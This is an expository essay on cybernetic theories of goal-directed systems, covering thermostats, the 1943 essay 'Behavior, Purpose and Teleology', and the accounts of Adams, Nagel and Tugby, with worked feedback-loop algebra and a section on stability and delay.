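# Cybernetic models of goal-directed systems: goal states, causal dependence and feedback

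## The cybernetic account and the parts of a control loop

A goal-directed system is organised so that its behaviour brings about or maintains a particular outcome. A woodpecker hunting for grubs is one example, and many accounts also include the organs that regulate water in the blood, homing missiles and household thermostats. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s, offered an explanation of what these systems have in common. On this account, a system is goal-directed when it has an internal state that represents the goal, its behaviour depends causally on that state, and a feedback loop carries information about how far the world still is from the goal. Philosophers have used the account to make sense of talk about purposes in biology and engineering without attributing a mind to every purposeful thing.

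The usual example is the thermostat, and the names of its parts apply to any control loop. When someone sets a heating thermostat to 20 °C on a cold day, the temperature of the room is the *controlled variable*, the quantity that the loop keeps near a chosen value. Draughts, an open window and a cold front are *disturbances*, which would move the room away from 20 °C if the heating did nothing. A *sensor* registers the actual temperature. In older thermostats it is a strip of two metals bonded together, which bends as it warms because one metal expands more than the other. The dial supplies the *reference signal*, or set point, the internal value that the device compares with the sensed temperature. A *comparator* computes the difference between the two, called the *error*. At 18 °C the error is two degrees, and it switches on the boiler, which is the *effector*, the part that acts on the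 world. The room warms, the error shrinks, and the boiler goes off. Engineers call a loop in which the error causes an action that reduces it *negative feedback*.

These names refer to functions, and a system need not have a separate component for each. In a thermostat with a metal strip, the dial moves an electrical contact, the strip bends towards or away from it, and the gap between them serves as the comparator. In a car's cruise control, the speedometer is the sensor and the engine is the effector.

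The goal state is easily confused with the goal representation. The goal state is the room being at 20 °C, a condition of the world that may or may not hold. The goal representation is the position of the thermostat's dial, which is present in the thermostat whether the room is at 20 °C or 12 °C.

### The problem of future causes

Someone who says that a boiler came on *in order to* warm the room explains an event by a state that does not exist until later. Philosophers call such explanations teleological, from the Greek *telos*, "end". The trouble with them is that causes come before their effects. Garson's *Function and Teleology* gives a biological example. A kidney must already be part of the organism before it can filter blood, so it is unclear how its filtering can explain why it is there. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, the idea that a state which does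 not yet exist could influence the present seems unscientific, if not mystical, to a Newtonian scientist.

Tugby, in *Teleology*, thinks the worry about backward causation rests partly on a misunderstanding, because a teleological explanation does not require the future event ever to happen. A knife has the function of cutting even if nobody cuts anything with it. Similarly, a boiler may light in order to warm the room and break down before the room is warm. A warm room that never comes about cannot have lit the boiler, so the example rules out backward causation but makes the need for some other cause more pressing.

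Human action is commonly explained by present mental states. In Garson's example, a person who exercises for the sake of her health is moved by her present mental representation of being healthy, together with her other beliefs and desires, and not by her future health. The cybernetic account keeps this structure but does not require a mind. At six o'clock the thermostat's dial is set to 20 °C and its strip has bent to the position it takes at 18 °C. Both are physical facts that precede the lighting of the boiler. The explanation seems to refer to the future only because one of these present causes, the dial setting, stands for a temperature that has not yet been reached. The biologist Ernst Mayr treated organisms similarly. He called a process "teleonomic" if an internal program, a store of coded information already in place, controls it and leads it towards an end.

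### The 1943 classification

The founding statement of the cybernetic view grew out of war work. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes as a device for forecasting from tracking data where an aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. They then wrote a short essay on purpose in general with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying any object, living or not, through its output and the relation of that output to its input, leaving aside its internal structure. The essay called this method behaviouristic and used it to sort behaviour by a series of divisions, each splitting the first class named in the previous one.

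| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object is the source of the energy in its output | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Purposeful or random | Whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo. Not purposeful: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way | Feedback: a machine steering towards a moving light. Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
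| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object extrapolates the path of its goal | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse will be. Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Predictive behaviour can be divided into orders. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

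The second division excludes many machines that people make for a purpose. A clock serves its maker, but its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun serves its user, but it can also be fired at random. The torpedo differs because pursuing a target is part of how it works, and Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines intrinsically purposeful. A thermostat belongs with the torpedo, although it fits their wording less well. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. A torpedo reaches such a condition when it hits a ship, whereas a thermostat keeps regulating the temperature without reaching one.

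Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague, and they used feedback to make the idea of purpose precise. Engineers used the word "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, a device has feedback when some of its output energy returns as input, as in an amplifier, where the returning energy adds to the signal. In the restricted sense, the margin of error between an object and a relatively specific goal controls the object's behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues adopted the restricted sense and used "teleological behaviour" to mean behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism and involves no cause that comes after its effect.

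"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is not wholly consistent about how much feedback purpose needs. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but its classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses from the retina would probably not reach the muscles in time to correct it. The most likely reconciliation is that signals from the frog aim the strike but do not guide it once it has begun. The thermostat clearly uses feedback, since the room's temperature keeps switching the boiler on and off for as long as the system runs.

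"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also applies the scheme to physiology. A light-seeking machine with too little damping overshoots its target, turns back too sharply, overshoots by more and finally misses. The paper compares this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. From this explicit analogy, it conjectures that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

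Rosenblueth and colleagues seem to locate the goal in more than one place. They wrote of signals "from the goal", which suits a torpedo, because a ship gives off something that a torpedo can detect, but not a thermostat, because while the room is at 18 °C there is no room at 20 °C to send a signal. They defined the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", interpreted apparently by an observer. Yet they also insisted that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. A person who decides to drink selects the purpose and the muscles follow, whereas an experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex gets movement without, in their phrase, tripping a purpose. This claim is about something inside the organism, which a method confined to inputs and outputs cannot examine.

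They also declined to discuss causality at all. Leaving causes out of the definition avoids the problem of future causes, but it doesn't identify the present state that causes the behaviour. Commentators therefore classify the essay differently. Tugby describes it as behaviourist in approach, while Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, lists it among the accounts that characterise goal-directed systems by their internal causal structure. The essay's stated method supports Tugby's reading, and its appeal to negative feedback supports Bedau's.

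### Adams's three conditions

In the 1970s philosophers were still arguing over whether science could do without words such as "goal" and "purpose". Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, observed that most who had taken up the question had tried to replace such terms with non-teleological ones, and named Charles Taylor and Larry Wright as notable exceptions. Simon's paper and the work of Frederick Adams belong to the same tradition as the 1943 essay. Adams gave the cybernetic account a stronger form in "A Goal-State Theory of Function Attributions" (1979). He wanted a theory on which a part has a function by contributing to a goal of the whole system, so he first needed to explain what makes a system goal-directed.

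He set three conditions. The system must contain an internal representation of the goal state. Information about the system's current state must return to it as input. This information must cause the behaviour that narrows the gap between the current state and the goal state. He introduced the model in 1979 and, as Adams and Mele note in *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, defended it fully in a 1982 dissertation.

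Cases of failure prompted the first condition. A missile may chase a decoy, and a boiler too small for the house may run all night while the room never gets above 16 °C. If a system has a goal only to the extent that it reaches it, these systems have no goal or the wrong one. Garson explains that Adams, like Manier in 1971, replied that a feedback system is goal-directed because an internal representation of the goal state governs it, whether or not it succeeds. Tugby cites Adams's own example, the temperature dial of a thermostat. In the cold house, the dial is set to 20 °C, so that is the boiler's goal even though the room never reaches it. The comparator receives the room's temperature from the sensor and the goal temperature from the dial, so neither signal has to come from a warm room that does not exist.

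To see the work that each condition does, it helps to remove them one at a time.

A room can return to a steady temperature without anything in it representing that temperature as a goal. Suppose the thermostat and boiler are replaced with an electric heater that always gives out 1,000 watts, and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outdoors. The room settles ten degrees above the outdoor temperature, where heat loss equals supply. When it is 10 °C outdoors, the room settles at 20 °C and drifts back to 20 after being aired for a few minutes. Nothing in this arrangement represents 20 °C, though someone who watched only a thermometer might well think it had a goal. When the outdoor temperature falls to 0 °C, the room settles at 10, whereas a thermostat with a large enough boiler would double the average heat to 2,000 watts and hold the room at 20. Principia Cybernetica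 Web similarly distinguishes goal-directedness from stability, saying that a goal-directed system has to intervene actively to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

In the next case, the thermostat and boiler are back in place, but the metal strip is jammed in the position it takes at 15 °C. The dial is still set to 20, the circuit stays closed, and the boiler keeps running as the room passes 25 °C. A signal still reaches the comparator, but it no longer carries information about the room. Adams and Mele use "information" in a technical sense, in which a signal can carry the information that something is the case only if it is the case. In this sense, the jammed strip fails to inform the comparator rather than misinforming it. Cybernetics has long emphasized information. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the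 field's origins, treats considerations of energy as irrelevant and describes information as what goes round the circuit.

In the last case, the dial and the strip work perfectly, but the wire to the boiler is cut and the boiler runs on a timer that an engineer has matched to the house in mild weather. On ordinary days the room stays near 20 °C, and the thermostat registers every deviation correctly. When someone leaves a window open, the timer keeps to its schedule and the room goes cold. This arrangement has a goal representation and information about the room, but neither affects what the boiler does.

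The heater and the timer also show how Adams's account differs from definitions that look only at behaviour. Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by persistence and plasticity, roughly the capacity to reach the same end in spite of interference and by different routes, and did not specify the mechanism. The heater and the timer would behave like thermostats over a narrow range of conditions, but an observer who tested them on colder days and with the windows open would see the difference. The two kinds of definition will therefore mostly agree about systems that work, but they disagree about systems that fail. The underpowered boiler shows no pattern of success from which an observer could infer that its goal is 20 °C, but Adams's account can still identify that goal from the dial setting.

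This advantage depends on the claim that the position of a dial literally represents a temperature. *Goal attributions in biology* notes that the study of animal cognition uses "goal-directed behaviour" more narrowly, for behaviour that results from a *mental* representation of a goal state. Adams required a representation but no mind, so his definition covers far more. Tugby doubts that anything as simple as a thermostat can represent except metaphorically. Garson points out that Adams also needs an account of representation that does not itself appeal to function. Adams wanted goals to explain functions, so if the dial represents 20 °C only because representing temperatures is its function, the explanation is circular.

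## Persistence, plasticity and the limits of judging by behaviour

A definition of goal-directedness based only on behaviour is attractive because anyone can check whether a system meets it without examining the system's internal workings. In 1945 the biologist E. S. Russell wrote that the hallmarks of goal-directed behaviour include "the use of alternative means towards the same end" and the achievement of results despite difficulties. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961) then tried to describe such behaviour without words like "end" and "goal", so that their definitions would not be circular.

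*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes two notions central to this work. A system has *plasticity* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It has *persistence* if it makes compensating changes that keep it on course when disturbances within a certain range occur. A falcon hunting over a field shows both, since it can reach its prey from wherever it starts and alters its flight when the prey runs. Braithwaite's "starting positions" included different environments as well as different places within the same environment.

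Nagel's standard example of a goal state was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. His analysis lists the parts of the system whose states affect the goal state, which here include the kidneys, the muscles and the skin. If a person drank an extra half-litre of water and the rest of the body carried on as before, the blood would become too dilute. Nagel called a change that would take the system out of its goal state, if everything else stayed the same, a *primary variation*. In a healthy body the kidneys pass more water and the blood returns to 90 per cent. Nagel called a system "directively organised" if a primary variation in one part leads to changes in others that keep or restore the goal state. He treated changes in the environment, such as a hot day, in the same way. Nagel and Braithwaite both held that directive organisation comes in degrees, depending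 on how wide a range of variations the system can absorb.

Mayr held that an internal program makes a process goal-directed. Nagel relied on behaviour instead, arguing that nobody observes the program when judging that a process has a goal, so the judgement must rest on something else. Samir Okasha replies in *Goal attributions in biology* that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is, since people may learn about an internal cause by watching its effects. The behavioural approach is still useful in practice because, as Tugby notes in *Teleology*, an investigator can test for plasticity and persistence before knowing what any part of the system is for. This matters to anyone who, like Nagel, wants to explain a part's function by its contribution to a goal.

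### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl satisfies both definitions. Wherever it is released inside the rim, it rolls down, overshoots a few times and comes to rest at the bottom, and it does the same after a push. Few people would say that the marble is pursuing the bottom. To exclude it, Nagel followed Sommerhoff in adding that the variables describing a system's parts must be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that the state of one part at any given moment must not fix the state of another at that moment.

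For a marble a small distance *x* from the centre of a round bowl of radius *R*, the force pushing it back along the surface is about *mgx*/*R*, where *m* is its mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The displacement therefore fixes the restoring force. By contrast, the amount of water in the blood does not fix how much water the kidneys pass. When the kidneys fail, a person can have too much water in the blood while the kidneys pass very little. Nagel's own illustration was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. Nagel pointed out that when the governor is not hitched to the engine, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms.

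Nagel needs the qualification about hitching because the spread of the arms does depend on the speed in a running engine, which is how the governor functions. He therefore has to test for independence with the connection removed. But removing the bowl has a similar effect on the marble. On a level table, it can lie any distance from a given spot with no force drawing it back. Nagel's defenders can reply that the bowl does not connect two parts, because only the marble moves. Garson similarly describes a ball as internally homogeneous, whereas standard goal-directed systems have distinct parts that contribute in different ways. This seems a better reason for excluding the marble, but it depends more on how the system is built than on independence.

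The condition also admits doubtful systems that do have distinct parts. Two water tanks connected by a pipe, with their surfaces level, are an example. If someone pours water into the left tank, water flows through the pipe until the surfaces are level again. With the pipe shut, any level in one tank can occur with any level in the other, so the two levels are as independent as the speed of the engine and the spread of the governor's arms. The tanks therefore appear to be directively organised towards equal levels, though they are no better a candidate for having a goal than the marble. Nagel also required the goal state to be distinctive of the system, but this does not seem to exclude the tanks, since levelling out is perhaps their most distinctive behaviour.

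Other theorists have required negative feedback. Tugby thinks this complements Nagel's condition, since he finds it hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent. Whether this requirement excludes the tanks depends on what counts as an error. The difference between the levels drives the flow that reduces it, which looks like negative feedback, but the tanks have no comparator and no reference signal.

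Another option is to count the marble as goal-directed. Tugby asks why, if directive organisation comes in degrees, a marble should not be goal-directed to a very low degree. It can withstand pushes inside the bowl and almost nothing else. The drawback is that there is then no sharp boundary between goal-directedness and ordinary stability, and a thermostat differs from a marble only in how much it can withstand.

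### Taylor's criticism of the 1943 essay

Worries about breadth go back to the first philosophical attack on Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed a critique by Richard Taylor, a reply from two of the three authors, and a rejoinder by Taylor.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the essay's definition of behaviour lets a perfectly still object exhibit "behaviour" if the things around it are moving. The essay also defined a goal in terms of correlation without defining correlation. Taylor took the word in its general sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and by that standard almost any outcome could qualify as a goal. He also discussed a pendulum, which returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind, and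 doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor's criticisms, Rosenblueth and Wiener described a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down (quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*). They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. It may make no difference to predicting what the car will do next, but an opponent can still say that the mechanical car's purpose belongs to whoever built it. Rosenblueth and Wiener answered that a designer's intentions do not settle what a machine is directed towards, since a designer may build a weapon that, contrary to those intentions, seeks out and kills innocent people.

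They seem to have accepted very simple cases of goal-directedness. According to Tugby, they cited a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples, although the 1943 essay had used a roulette wheel to illustrate behaviour without a purpose. A weighted wheel tends towards one final position, which satisfies their definition, but most critics think a goal requires more than that.

They also complained that Taylor had not said what he took purpose to be. He accepted the complaint and gave an account in terms of desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. This account does not extend easily to torpedoes, but it allows a person to have a purpose that nothing in the world ever satisfies. Taylor's rejoinder was among the first papers to use such cases against the cybernetic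 view.

### Goals that are never reached

The philosopher Lowell Nissen called Braithwaite's account and others like it "trial and success" theories. In these theories, an observer watches systems of some kind reach an outcome by various routes and despite various disturbances, and takes that outcome to be their goal. But many goals are never reached. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up, and scientists may search for an element that does not exist. Plasticity requires alternative routes to the outcome, and there are no routes to an outcome that cannot occur. The 1943 essay has a further difficulty. Rosenblueth and colleagues required "signals from the goal", and, as Nissen and Garson observe, a target that does not exist cannot send them.

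A person can also have a goal without persisting in it. Okasha notes in *Goal attributions in biology* that people pursue goals fleetingly, switch to others or give up. A woman who stops looking for her keys after a minute still had the goal of finding them during that minute.

Braithwaite could have dropped the requirement that the outcome occur. The philosopher Israel Scheffler considered this amendment in 1963 and found that it removes the only thing that identified the goal. He described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching fits the hypothesis that the cat is trying to catch a mouse no better than the hypothesis that it is trying to catch a bird. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

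In *Teleology*, Tugby says that his baby son has presumably cried at night while both parents slept through it. The crying alone could have been for milk, play or a cuddle. Tugby stresses that the problem goes beyond observers' limited knowledge. If having a goal consists in showing a certain pattern of behaviour, and the pattern fits several goals equally well, then nothing makes one of them the baby's goal. A strict behaviourist could accept this, but would have to say that a hungry baby whom nobody fed was not crying for milk in particular.

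### What the cat would do if a mouse appeared

The natural remedy is to consider what a system would do as well as what it does. Andrew Woodfield, himself a critic of the behavioural approach, pointed this out in 1976. Philosophers call statements about what would have happened in different circumstances *counterfactuals*. Sommerhoff had already used them in his definitions, and Nagel slipped into using one when he wrote that the kidneys, muscles and skin would have responded differently had there been more or less water in the blood. On this proposal, the crouching of Scheffler's cat is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse by persistent means if one appeared.

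This proposal works well for simple regulators. The underpowered boiler would hold the house at 20 °C in milder weather, so an observer could work out its goal without reading the dial. The proposal is harder to apply to animals. Tugby argues that it faces the same problem as later attempts to define *dispositions*, such as fragility or solubility, by what an object would do if struck or put in water.

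One kind of counterexample comes from C. B. Martin, who imagined a device that cuts the power to a live wire at the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it. In Tugby's parallel case, a cat is crouching to catch a mouse, but its owner would offer it some salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, so the counterfactual is false even though the cat now has the goal of catching one. Nissen described a similar case in 1981, well before Martin's paper, in which a person has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

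David Lewis replied to cases like Martin's by adding a condition that the object must keep the internal property underlying the disposition throughout the process. A similar condition for the cat would hold the relevant features of its mind and body fixed, which solves the salmon case but not cases of outside interference. Uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction, apparently without changing anything intrinsic to the uranium. Tugby finds the same structure in Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that tries to kill but systematically only wounds. If the prey's shadows disorientate the bird every time, it would wound its prey in all the relevant circumstances, so the counterfactual test would identify wounding as its goal.

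Scheffler had noticed the opposite fault: the test yields too many goals. If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go after that too, so its crouching would count as directed towards cream. A defender could require the crouching itself to be a useful stage in the pursuit, since a cat gains nothing by stalking a bowl. But crouching would be just as useful if a bird landed in front of the hole, so this restriction does not rule out either of Scheffler's original hypotheses.

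Woodfield suggested specifying that no obstacles are present. Tugby objects that nobody could list every obstacle, because there are indefinitely many. If an "obstacle" is instead whatever would prevent the outcome, the analysis amounts to saying that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of any outcome. Appealing to "ideal conditions" is circular, since one has to know the cat's goal to know which conditions are ideal for it. A more promising suggestion, from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's work on dispositions, is that an object need only respond in a suitable proportion of cases. This could discount an owner with salmon as a rare case, but Ehring's bird misses every time, and critics worry that this proposal may be trivial too.

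Tugby does not claim to have shown that a satisfactory counterfactual definition is impossible. His examples are a weaker objection to using counterfactuals as evidence of a goal than to using them to define one. An experimenter who presents a crouching cat with mice, birds and cream on different days will learn a good deal about what it wants, even if no list of such results amounts to wanting something.

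### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby's own proposal reverses Nagel's order of explanation. In *Teleology* he discusses another of Scheffler's animals, a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. On Nagel's approach, facts about what the dog would do if the door opened must determine what its goal is. Tugby thinks it more plausible that the dog would leave because leaving is its goal.

He draws on philosophers who treat dispositions as *powers*, real properties of things that cannot be reduced to facts about what would happen. A sugar lump that never meets water is still soluble, and on this view its solubility is still directed towards dissolving. Goal-directedness would then also be a power, but one that a complex system can exercise from many starting points and despite obstacles. Failure no longer poses a special problem, because any power may go unexercised.

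Defenders of powers disagree about what a power's directedness is. George Molnar compared it to the way a thought can be about something that does not exist. Alexander Bird, and Tugby in earlier work, treated it as a relation between properties, and Nick Kroll takes being directed at an end as basic. Tugby does not choose between these views in *The property of goal-directedness*, and he acknowledges some drawbacks of the general approach. If a little plasticity and persistence is enough for goal-directedness, most or even all powers may be goal-directed, which raises the problem of the marble again. It is also unclear whether the approach can handle goals that are impossible to achieve.

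Scheffler's cat raises a further difficulty for Tugby. A cat has the power to catch mice even while asleep, and the power to pursue cream even while crouching at a mousehole. To identify the goal of the crouching, Tugby must say which power the cat is exercising. Calling the powers irreducible does not answer this, and the most obvious place to look for an answer is inside the cat.

### What a goal representation would settle

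Adams's requirement of an internal representation, which the thermostat's dial illustrates, offers an answer of this kind. If an inner state that stands for catching a mouse is making the cat crouch, then catching a mouse is its goal, even if no mouse appears and even if the cat would also take cream. When the owner brings salmon, a different representation guides the cat's behaviour, so its goal changes, but its earlier goal is still clear. Ehring's bird has the goal of killing because its inner state represents killing, however often it fails. The salmon heading for a dry stream can have the goal of reaching it without receiving any signal from it. The requirement also excludes the marble and the tanks, since nothing in them stands for the bottom of the bowl or for equal levels.

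Okasha reaches a similar view in *Goal attributions in biology*. He thinks behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined, and that theorists would do better to appeal directly to internal factors than to keep adding hypothetical behaviour. If goal-directed processes have something in common, he thinks the most promising candidate is an inner representation that helps to cause the process.

The appeal to representation still needs an account of what makes an inner state stand for one thing rather than another. Without one, the problem of multiple goals recurs, because the cat's inner state might stand for a mouse, for any small prey or for movement at the hole. Tugby adds that representing something that does not exist seems to require intentionality, the "aboutness" of thought, and that it is far from clear that intentionality can be explained without teleological ideas. Even if a representation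 is present, it may not be what produces the behaviour. A cat could have a mouse in mind but be crouching because it has heard a dog.

Some of the standard examples may also fall outside Adams's account. Nagel considered a tadpole's development into a frog a clear case of a goal-directed process, and he saw no useful sense in which the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire or a belief. Adams requires only a representation, not a desire, but the claim that genes represent the adult form is more controversial than the claim that brain states represent the world. If neither the genes nor anything else in the tadpole represents the adult form, then on Adams's account the tadpole's development has no goal, even if it reliably produces a frog.

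## How a feedback loop holds a system to its goal

The cybernetic account explains persistence and plasticity as effects of how a feedback loop works. A little algebra shows why a loop with a reference signal resists disturbances, and why it can have a goal that it never reaches.

An ordinary thermostat is either on or off, but the calculation is easier for a heater whose power rises smoothly with the error. Let *q* be the temperature of the room, which the sensor registers accurately. Let *d* be the temperature the room would have with the heating off, *o* the number of degrees that the heating adds, and *r* the reference signal. The *gain*, *G*, is the number of degrees of heating that the loop supplies for each degree of error. Then

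*q* = *o* + *d*

*o* = *G*(*r* − *q*)

The first equation describes the room and the second describes the controller. Once the room has settled, both hold at the same time. Putting the second into the first gives *q* = *G*(*r* − *q*) + *d*, and collecting the terms in *q* gives

*q* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*)

Suppose the dial is at 20 °C, the gain is 19 and the unheated room would be at 5 °C. The room settles at (380 + 5)/20 = 19.25 °C. The remaining error of 0.75 °C produces 19 × 0.75 = 14.25 °C of heating, exactly enough to raise the room from 5 °C to 19.25 °C.

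Now a cold front lowers the unheated temperature, *d*, by ten degrees to −5 °C. The room settles at (380 − 5)/20 = 18.75 °C, only half a degree lower than before, because the heating has risen from 14.25 to 23.75 degrees. If the weather recovers and someone turns the dial up 2 degrees to 22 °C, the room settles at (418 + 5)/20 = 21.15 °C, a rise of 1.9 degrees. In general, the loop divides any change in the disturbance by 1 + *G* and multiplies any change in the reference signal by *G*/(1 + *G*), which is close to 1 when the gain is high. This persistence, which the formula quantifies, keeps the room temperature close to the dial setting when either the dial or the weather changes.

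The range of disturbances the loop can absorb depends on the effector rather than the gain. A boiler that can heat a room to at most 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature cannot get it above 15 °C when it is −5 °C outdoors, whatever the value of *G*.

In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin (2013) uses gain and energy to distinguish control from equilibrium. The push that displaces a pendulum, or the marble in its bowl, also supplies the energy that returns it to rest. A boiler gets its energy from burning gas instead, so a small deviation can trigger a large correction. Yin's criterion also gives a reason to exclude the two connected water tanks, since the water that someone pours in supplies all the energy for the levelling.

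The proportional loop never quite reaches its reference signal, because with no error there would be no heating. Camhi's 1984 textbook *Neuroethology* makes a similar argument about a fly that stands inside a rotating striped cylinder and turns with the stripes. It concludes that the fly can never fully keep up, because stripes that stood still on its eye would give it nothing to respond to. Yin objects that the slipping of the stripes is the fly's sensory input, and that the error arises only inside its brain. But if the fly's reference signal is zero slip, the input and the error have the same size, so Camhi's conclusion holds for any proportional loop, though not for a loop that accumulates its corrections.

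### Gain, delay and instability

In such a loop the heating keeps its last level and adds a correction at each step:

*o*(*t* + 1) = *o*(*t*) + *k*(*r* − *q*(*t*))

Here *t* counts the steps, which might each last a quarter of an hour, and *k* sets the size of the correction for each degree of error. The heating stops changing only when *q* equals *r*, so a constant disturbance of any size leaves no error once the heating settles. Engineers call this integral control, and some bacteria use a version of it.

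A disturbance that keeps changing does leave an error. If the unheated temperature falls by one degree at every step and *k* is 0.5, the room ends up two degrees below the dial setting, where each correction exactly offsets the next fall.

Whether the loop settles depends on *k*. Write *e*(*t*) for the error *r* − *q*(*t*). With *d* constant, the room warms by exactly as much as the heating increases, so *q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) + *k e*(*t*), and therefore

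*e*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *k*) *e*(*t*)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. The error approaches zero if this factor is between −1 and 1, so *k* must be between 0 and 2. The table starts with the heating off, the room at 5 °C and the dial at 20 °C.

| *k* | Temperature at successive steps (°C) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 12.5, 16.3, 18.1, 19.1 | Approaches 20 from below |
| 1 | 5, 20, 20, 20, 20 | Arrives in one step |
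| 1.5 | 5, 27.5, 16.3, 21.9, 19.1 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2.2 | 5, 38, −1.6, 45.9, −11.1 | Swings more and more widely |

At exactly *k* = 2, the room would swing between 5 °C and 35 °C forever. The last row applies to equipment that can cool as well as heat. An ordinary heater would eventually alternate between high power and no power.

The loop in the last row has a reference signal of 20 °C, an accurate sensor and a working comparator. Every correction is in the right direction but too large. It seems natural to say that the loop has the goal of 20 °C and fails to reach it. Adams's third condition mentions only behaviour that narrows the gap, and here the gap widens, so the condition needs a generous reading to allow this. He could require only that each correction have the right sign. If *k* were negative, the sign would be wrong and the loop would drive the room steadily away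 from 20 °C, which engineers call positive feedback.

Delay makes instability more likely. In a shower at the end of a long pipe, a bather who finds the water cold turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, and is then scalded. If the heating controller receives each temperature reading one step late, the error follows *e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k e*(*t* − 1) and dies away only if *k* is between 0 and 1. A value of 1.5, which let the error settle when there was no delay, now produces growing swings. The drinking tremor that Rosenblueth and colleagues compared to an underdamped machine is a similar kind of failure.

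High gain and delay are hard to combine in the proportional loop too. If the heating at each step were 19 times the error at the previous step, an extra degree of error would become 19 degrees in the other direction one step later. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers on behaviour, William Powers shows that the loop settles if its output moves only a fraction *K* of the way towards the computed value at each step. *K* must be smaller than 2/(1 + *G*), which is 0.1 for the heated room. With *K* at half this limit, the room reaches its steady temperature in one step. Limiting *K* allows the loop to settle without changing the final temperature, which is still 19.25 °C.

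### What a single loop cannot do

A single loop provides one kind of plasticity. With *k* between 0 and 2, it brings the room to 20 °C from any starting temperature, provided the equipment is powerful enough, and it uses different amounts of heating on different days to do so. Human movement shows similar variation. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, whom Yin quotes, compared an athlete's running steps to coins of the same value. He thought sensory corrections made the steps alike, and that ten identical sets of impulses to the muscles would produce ten different and ugly steps.

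But the heating loop can vary only one thing. If the boiler breaks down, the loop cannot light a fire or close a window instead. Yin makes the same point about the loop that regulates body temperature. It can make a person sweat, but it does not detect smoke or flames, and sweating does not get the person out of a burning room. It also fails if the effect of its action is reversed. If an experimenter arranged for sweating to heat the room, the loop would respond to the extra heat with more sweating.

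Yin describes a similar case in pigeons. The birds learned to approach and peck a lit key that regularly preceded food. When experimenters then made a peck cancel the food, the birds did not immediately peck less. By contrast, a person who finds that a door opens by pulling rather than pushing can switch to the opposite action for the same end. Yin attributes this ability to a higher system that selects among several lower loops.

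A feedback loop that acts only on the present error can also fail when reaching the goal requires a detour. Suppose a dog sees food through a fence that has a gap ten metres to the left. A loop that reduces the distance to the food at every moment would hold the dog against the fence, because any step towards the gap increases the distance. To get round, the dog needs something that makes the gap its temporary destination. This could be a higher loop that changes the reference position of a lower one when progress stops, or planning, in which the animal compares the likely results of several routes before taking any of them.

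Heating engineers use a simple form of nested feedback. An outer loop compares the room's temperature with the dial setting and sets the reference temperature for the water in the radiators, perhaps raising it from 50 °C to 60 °C when the room is too cold. An inner loop keeps the water at that reference temperature. If the gas pressure drops, the inner loop corrects the water temperature before the room has cooled much. The outer loop thus changes the inner loop's goal to achieve its own.

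### Perceptual control theory

Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, built a theory of behaviour on this arrangement. In the 1950s he worked with Robert Clark and Robert McFarland at a veterans' hospital in Chicago, and in 1960 the three published a general feedback theory of human behaviour. Powers developed it in his book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), and it later became known as perceptual control theory. Its central claim is that organisms control what they sense by varying what they do.

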